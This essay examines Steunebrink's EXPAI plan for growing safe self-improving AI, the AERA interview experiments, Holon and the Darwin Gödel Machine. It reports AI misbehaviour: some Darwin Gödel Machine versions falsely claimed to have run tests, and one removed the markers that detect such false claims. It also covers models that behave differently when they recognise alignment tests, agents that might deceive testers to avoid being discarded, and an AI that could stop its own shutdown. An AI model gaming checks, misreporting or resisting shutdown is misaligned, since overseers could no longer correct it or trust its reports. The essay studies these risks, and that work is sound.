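In his 2017 slides, Steunebrink argued that the teaching must finish while people can still control the AI system directly, and that the system's ethical values must have settled into stable constraints by then. He reasoned that a controller must be at least as powerful as what it controls, so if AI systems become much more powerful than people and their tools, only the systems themselves will be able to control what they do. He called the cutoff the "deadline of control". It falls before an AI can stop someone from pressing its off-switch, by force or persuasion.

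According to Kumar's 2016 profile, Steunebrink thought that values had to become constraints in a system that could simulate the results of its actions, so that the system would be compelled to protect those values. Presumably it would also reject any plan that let someone tamper with them.

The deadline may arrive before the teaching can be finished. To understand a constraint against frightening people, the robot must learn what frightens and reassures them, but the same knowledge would help it talk someone out of pressing the off-switch. Teachers would have to finish after the system knew enough to understand its values and before it knew enough to resist control, and there may be no such period. The slides also include no way to measure how close the deadline is.

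Steunebrink concluded that teachers bear more responsibility than programmers. He objected that a draft Asilomar principle on responsibility covered only designers and builders and omitted everything an AI learns after it starts running. He wanted to hold teachers responsible, along with the people and institutions that accredit, manage and monitor them. This makes sense for knowledge and habits the system learns from experience, but teaching cannot repair a mistake in the protected routines that generate subgoals, which the designers write. Steunebrink's own list of what people must get right begins with the architecture at start-up.

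How the teaching would work remained vague. During a week in Reykjavik in May 2016, Steunebrink, Thórisson and their colleagues drew up requirements for a method of making an EXPAI system understand ethical values and feel bound by them. That October, Kumar described these requirements as "so far unpublished" and reported that Steunebrink had tried out key parts of the method on audiences at two meetings. Testing whether the method worked, rather than whether other researchers found it convincing, would require a trial on a learning system. The group was still deciding what to teach, in what order, and how to test what a system had understood. The 2017 slides call for many pressure tests over time but do not describe any.

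### Systems that recognise tests

A system might behave well in a test only because it recognises the test. Steunebrink and colleagues' brief answer was to test the system regularly as it grows, "before the system becomes too powerful (or capable of deception)".

Early testing helps, but an EXPAI system never stops learning. A robot that passes at six months may have very different granules at two years, so people would have to keep testing it, and eventually they would be testing a system that could deceive them. A system can also learn to behave differently during tests without intending to deceive. If the manager always carries a clipboard during tests and corrects the robot for driving too close to people, the robot may learn only that it gets corrected when the clipboard is there. The padded dummies create a similar problem because they make a test easy to recognise as well as safe.

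Steunebrink and colleagues list staying alive among an agent's possible long-term requirements, and say that a stakeholder may send an agent that fails a test "to the trash bin". An agent that had this requirement and knew what could follow a failure could have a reason to deceive its testers if it had not adopted the values under test.

Language models work very differently from EXPAI systems, but they show that the danger is real. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings, and that readers should weigh this absence alongside the findings on the model's awareness of evaluation.

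OpenAI found that by the end of one kind of training, some models reasoned so elaborately about how they would be graded that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in an alignment test. A model can also recognise such a test but wrongly conclude, for instance, that graders will reward it for following dangerous instructions. Since this reasoning had become elaborate by the end of training, testing earlier, as Steunebrink proposed, might avoid some of the difficulty, but the finished model would still need to be tested.

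People testing an EXPAI system would have the advantage of being able to read its granules. They could search for one that links the manager's clipboard to slower driving, then repeat the test with the manager out of sight. The search would work less well for granules that the system had compiled into machine code, which could include a rule about clipboards after years of frequent tests.

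## Did the approach work, and did anyone take it up?

EXPAI was backed by one working system, AERA, which a European team had built before the grant began. AERA learned to conduct a simple interview by watching two people do it. This supports EXPAI's account of how a machine can learn through small additions to its knowledge. It is not evidence of safety, because nobody gave AERA an ethical constraint and then tested whether it would break that constraint under pressure. Most of the later work that clearly builds on AERA comes from the people who made it. Other systems have since replaced proofs with trials too, but that does not show that they learned from EXPAI.

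### The interview experiments

AERA came out of HUMANOBS, a project to build humanoids that learn social skills by observation. The European Union granted the project 2 million euros in 2009, according to the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines (IIIM), where some of AERA's developers worked. Steunebrink and colleagues later called AERA a proof of concept for EXPAI, and cited its published experiments instead of reporting new ones.

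In those experiments, Nivel, Steunebrink and colleagues had two people hold a mock television interview over a kind of video link. Each person saw the other as an animated figure behind a desk with objects on it. Sensors tracked their heads and arms, and software turned their speech into time-stamped words. An AERA agent called S1 received all this data and watched until it could predict every major type of event. It then replaced either the interviewer or the interviewee and continued the interview with the other person.

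In the first experiment, the interviewer asked the interviewee to move coloured cubes and spheres around the desk, and the interviewee did so without speaking. In the second, the two discussed how to recycle objects such as a glass bottle and a newspaper, using a vocabulary of 100 words. Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2014), in *Autonomous Acquisition of Natural Language*, add the length of the sessions they recorded with S1 afterwards:

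| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Observation time | about 2.5 minutes | about 20 hours |
| Turns observed | about 17 | about 8,000 |
| Recorded sessions with S1 | about 10 minutes | about 15 minutes |
| Errors by S1 | 0 | 0 |

S1 started with a seed that contained basic commands, such as "grab" and "point at", and granules that predicted their effects, for example that an object moves with the hand that has grabbed it. The seed also listed the kinds of data S1 would receive, such as an object's colour and a speaker's role, but the designers supplied no grammar. It included a few goals, one of which was to please the interviewer. S1 achieved this goal whenever the interviewer said "thank you" or asked a new question.

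S1 worked out the rest by observation. It learned that it could move an object by grabbing it and then moving its own hand, or by asking the other person to move it. It learned to point when it said "there", and learned that "it" meant the object involved in its most valuable current goals. As interviewee, S1 could then work backwards from a "thank you". It needed the cube to be where the interviewer had pointed, so it had to move the cube there, which meant grabbing it first.

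The most impressive result came when S1 had to keep an interview within a time limit. It had watched the interviewer interrupt the interviewee towards the end, when time was running out. When S1 took over as interviewer, the interviewee deliberately spent too long on the first questions, which S1 had never seen anyone do. S1 predicted that the interview would overrun, and interrupted. If it had only memorised when interviewers interrupt, it would probably have waited until near the end, so it seems to have learned what an interruption achieves.

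### Limits of the evidence

The two people S1 watched in the interviews were developers of the system, and it then performed with the same two people. Nivel, Steunebrink and colleagues expected its skills to carry over to others, because the pair were not trained actors and did not follow a script, but a session with a stranger would have tested this better. The pair had also agreed on which behaviours to use and tried not to make mistakes, and the speech software discarded any word outside the list of 100. Nivel and colleagues acknowledge that incorrect language would have pushed the observation time well above 20 hours.

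There was also no rival system for comparison, so we don't know whether another learning method would have needed more or less than 20 hours. The developers compared S1's sessions with those between the two people, using a method that finds sequences of events that recur with similar timing, such as a question, a glance at the desk and a reply. S1 matched the people on the short sequences and showed somewhat fewer of the complex ones, which is good evidence that it behaved like the people it learned from.

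The error count is less conclusive than it looks. The two people took about 8,000 turns in 20 hours, or 400 an hour. At that pace, 15 minutes with S1 would contain about 100 turns. Suppose S1 had a 3 percent chance of making a mistake on each turn. Its chance of getting through all 100 without one would be

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

So the recordings are consistent with an error rate of up to about 3 percent, which would be excellent for a conversation about bottles but far too high for a constraint against injuring people.

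S1 also lacked parts of the design that the argument for recursive self-improvement depends on. It had no curiosity, so it learned only when something surprised it. The developers had tried hand-written goals that made AERA experiment with its own movements, but they did not allow this in S1. AERA could also model its own operation, which would let it find chains of granules worth compiling into faster code, but S1 did not use this ability. The experiments demonstrate self-modification and learning, but not recursive self-improvement, and because the developers give a single observation time for each experiment, the results cannot show whether S1 got better at learning as it went along.

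The time limit was the closest the experiments came to the safety pressure tests that Steunebrink later proposed. S1 kept to the limit when someone made that difficult. But an overrun would have hurt nobody, and S1 did not have to choose between finishing on time and obeying a more important rule, such as never cutting off a guest in distress.

### What the grant produced

FLI had funded a growth control methodology that others could apply widely. In October 2016, Kumar listed four publications for the project, but one was the 2013 AERA report, published before the grant. The other three were the papers on recursive self-improvers, understanding and task theory, all from the same 2016 conference. The rest of the list was talks, workshops and visits, including the week in Reykjavik.

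These papers explain what a methodology would have to do, but another laboratory trying to follow them would still have had to invent the lessons, the tests and the pass marks. Steunebrink and colleagues end their paper by promising to formalise Test Theory and turn it into a tool. In January 2017, Steunebrink told a workshop audience that EXPAI was "not hot air" because at least one implementation, AERA, existed. His slides still presented pressure tests as something to be done.

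One obstacle was the amount of work involved. Kumar writes that a major issue for Steunebrink was that his method differed from the most popular ways of improving AI and required extensive in-person teaching. A laboratory would also have needed a system to teach, and AERA was hard to build. OpenAERA's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that AERA coordinates vast numbers of small parallel processes with a precision of a few milliseconds, that existing programming tools did not support this, and that many of the resulting problems are "only partially solved".

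### Steunebrink's next system

Steunebrink had meanwhile co-founded NNAISENSE, an AI company. By 2022, he was working with Eric Nivel, one of AERA's two original designers, and Jerry Swan at an organisation called General Systems Theory. *The Holon System* (Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel, 2022) presents a design for industrial automation intended to do "work on command", meaning that a machine responds at once when people change its task. For example, a manager could tell a factory robot to stop assembling one product and start on another, with a new list of defects to avoid, and the robot would reuse its existing knowledge.

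Much of this resembles EXPAI. Holon keeps its knowledge of the world separate from its goals and constraints, so people can change either at any time. It revises its knowledge after failed predictions and unexpected successes. It also works out the consequences of an action internally before carrying it out. Its exploration is more constrained than EXPAI's curiosity, because deadlines set by users steer it towards what matters for the task.

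The approach to safety has changed more. Holon relies on compositionality, which lets one work out the properties of a whole from those of its parts. Suppose one routine drives a robot down a corridor and another takes it round a corner. If each routine keeps the robot out of a forbidden area whenever it starts outside that area, then running one after the other will also keep it out, so nobody has to check the combined route from scratch. Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel make this kind of reasoning rigorous with category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures combine, and also draw on established methods for verifying software.

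In 2017, Steunebrink presented it as an advantage that an EXPAI system needed no reasoning or proofs about its self-modifications. Holon brings back reasoning about whether a safety property still holds when parts are combined, which is closer to the "verifiable safety" he had criticised that year. The 2016 paper had allowed for formal verification of some parts of a system, so this is only a partial reversal. The change is probably an improvement, because ratings based on experience are a poor guide to rare harms, and a rule about combinations can exclude some of them in advance. But the old objection to proofs still applies. If the robot's map puts the forbidden area in the wrong place, the robot can drive into it even when every step of the reasoning is correct.

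The paper does not take up EXPAI's plan for raising a machine. It favours viewing AI "as tool" rather than "as organism", and seeks safety through the machine's reasoning, without a programme of lessons and pressure tests. It cites the 2013 AERA report but not the 2016 paper that defined EXPAI. The paper is a short overview without experiments, and refers readers to *The Road to General Intelligence* for more detail. That 2022 book, by Swan, Nivel, Steunebrink and three others, describes a reference implementation.

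### AERA in Reykjavik

Thórisson's group at Reykjavik University and IIIM continued to develop AERA in Iceland. The name now also stands for Autonomous Empirical Reasoning Architecture. OpenAERA's *Welcome to AERA* lists the networking company Cisco Systems as a funder since 2019, so the work attracted commercial support after the EXPAI grant.

The newest papers in OpenAERA's *Publications* date from 2023. One deals with reasoning about causes under uncertainty, and another with systems that generate their own explanations. Both continue the group's earlier work on understanding. The group also followed up its call for a theory of tasks with SAGE, a 2020 platform for evaluating different kinds of learners, and a 2021 paper on the intricacy of tasks.

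The list includes the 2016 EXPAI paper, so the group still counts it as part of AERA's literature. But the list's section on evaluation and demonstration contains only five papers. Two describe the S1 interviews, and the other three concern ways of evaluating general-purpose learners. None of the five titles mentions safety or constraints, which suggests, though only weakly, that the group did more to measure a system's understanding than its obedience to constraints.

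### The Darwin Gödel Machine

OpenAERA describes AERA as the only system in existence for achieving bounded recursive self-improvement. That has been hard to maintain since 2025, when Zhang, Hu and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine, the program that rewrites its own code and tests the result. It works in a loop:

1. The system picks one version of itself from an archive, favouring versions that score well and have produced few successors.
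2. That version studies a record of its failures on programming tasks and proposes a change to its own code.
3. It makes the change, and the resulting new version attempts the tasks.
4. If the new version still works, it joins the archive, even when it scores lower than its parent, because a later version may build on it.

Besides its gains on SWE-bench, the system raised its success rate on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Since the tasks involve editing code, a version that gets better at them should also get better at editing itself, although the scores do not measure this directly. AERA has no comparable record of improvement over many generations.

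The Darwin Gödel Machine's changes are very different from granules. A single rewrite can alter a whole tool or the order in which the program works, while AERA adds one small link between two patterns. The Darwin Gödel Machine also scores each version as a whole, so a harmful change can survive if a helpful one in the same rewrite raises the total. AERA would rate the two separately, which should make the harmful one easier to find. However, the Darwin Gödel Machine tests a new version before anyone relies on it, whereas AERA tries out its additions while it is working.

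A language model proposes the Darwin Gödel Machine's rewrites, and the model's weights stay fixed. This complicates the Holon paper's argument that a trained network cannot be generally intelligent because it stops changing after deployment. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved a great deal by changing only the code around such a network. Still, most of its knowledge is in the network, which never changes and which people cannot easily read, whereas EXPAI's designers wanted all of the system's knowledge to be in granules.

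Zhang and colleagues saw their system cheat even though they ran it in isolated environments with time limits. Some versions falsely claimed to have run tests on their code. When the researchers asked the system to fix this, one version got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect false claims. Granule ratings are less vulnerable to this trick, because a granule gains influence by predicting events correctly, not by raising a total score. But an EXPAI system could still cheat on a goal tied to an observable sign. For instance, S1 would have met its goal of pleasing the interviewer if it had found a way to get a "thank you" without giving a useful answer.

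Both projects also began with Schmidhuber's Gödel machine and the difficulty of proving that a change will help. Testing changes is an obvious response to that difficulty, so the projects could resemble each other without any influence from EXPAI.

### Direct references to AERA

Direct references are better evidence of influence, and the traceable ones are about how AERA learns. *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (2023), a review of systems that build up knowledge somewhat as children do, describes how AERA uses the same small models to make predictions and pursue goals. It credits Thórisson with requiring an architecture that grows from a seed, whereas most designers plan the overall structure by hand.

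*ActPC-Chem* (2024) proposes a system of rules that can rewrite other rules, and compares the system's cycle of predicting, measuring the error and revising the rules with AERA's. But it does not adopt AERA's design. It treats AERA's specific choices about rules, learning and attention as unnecessary for its purposes and not always a good fit with the mathematics and software it uses.
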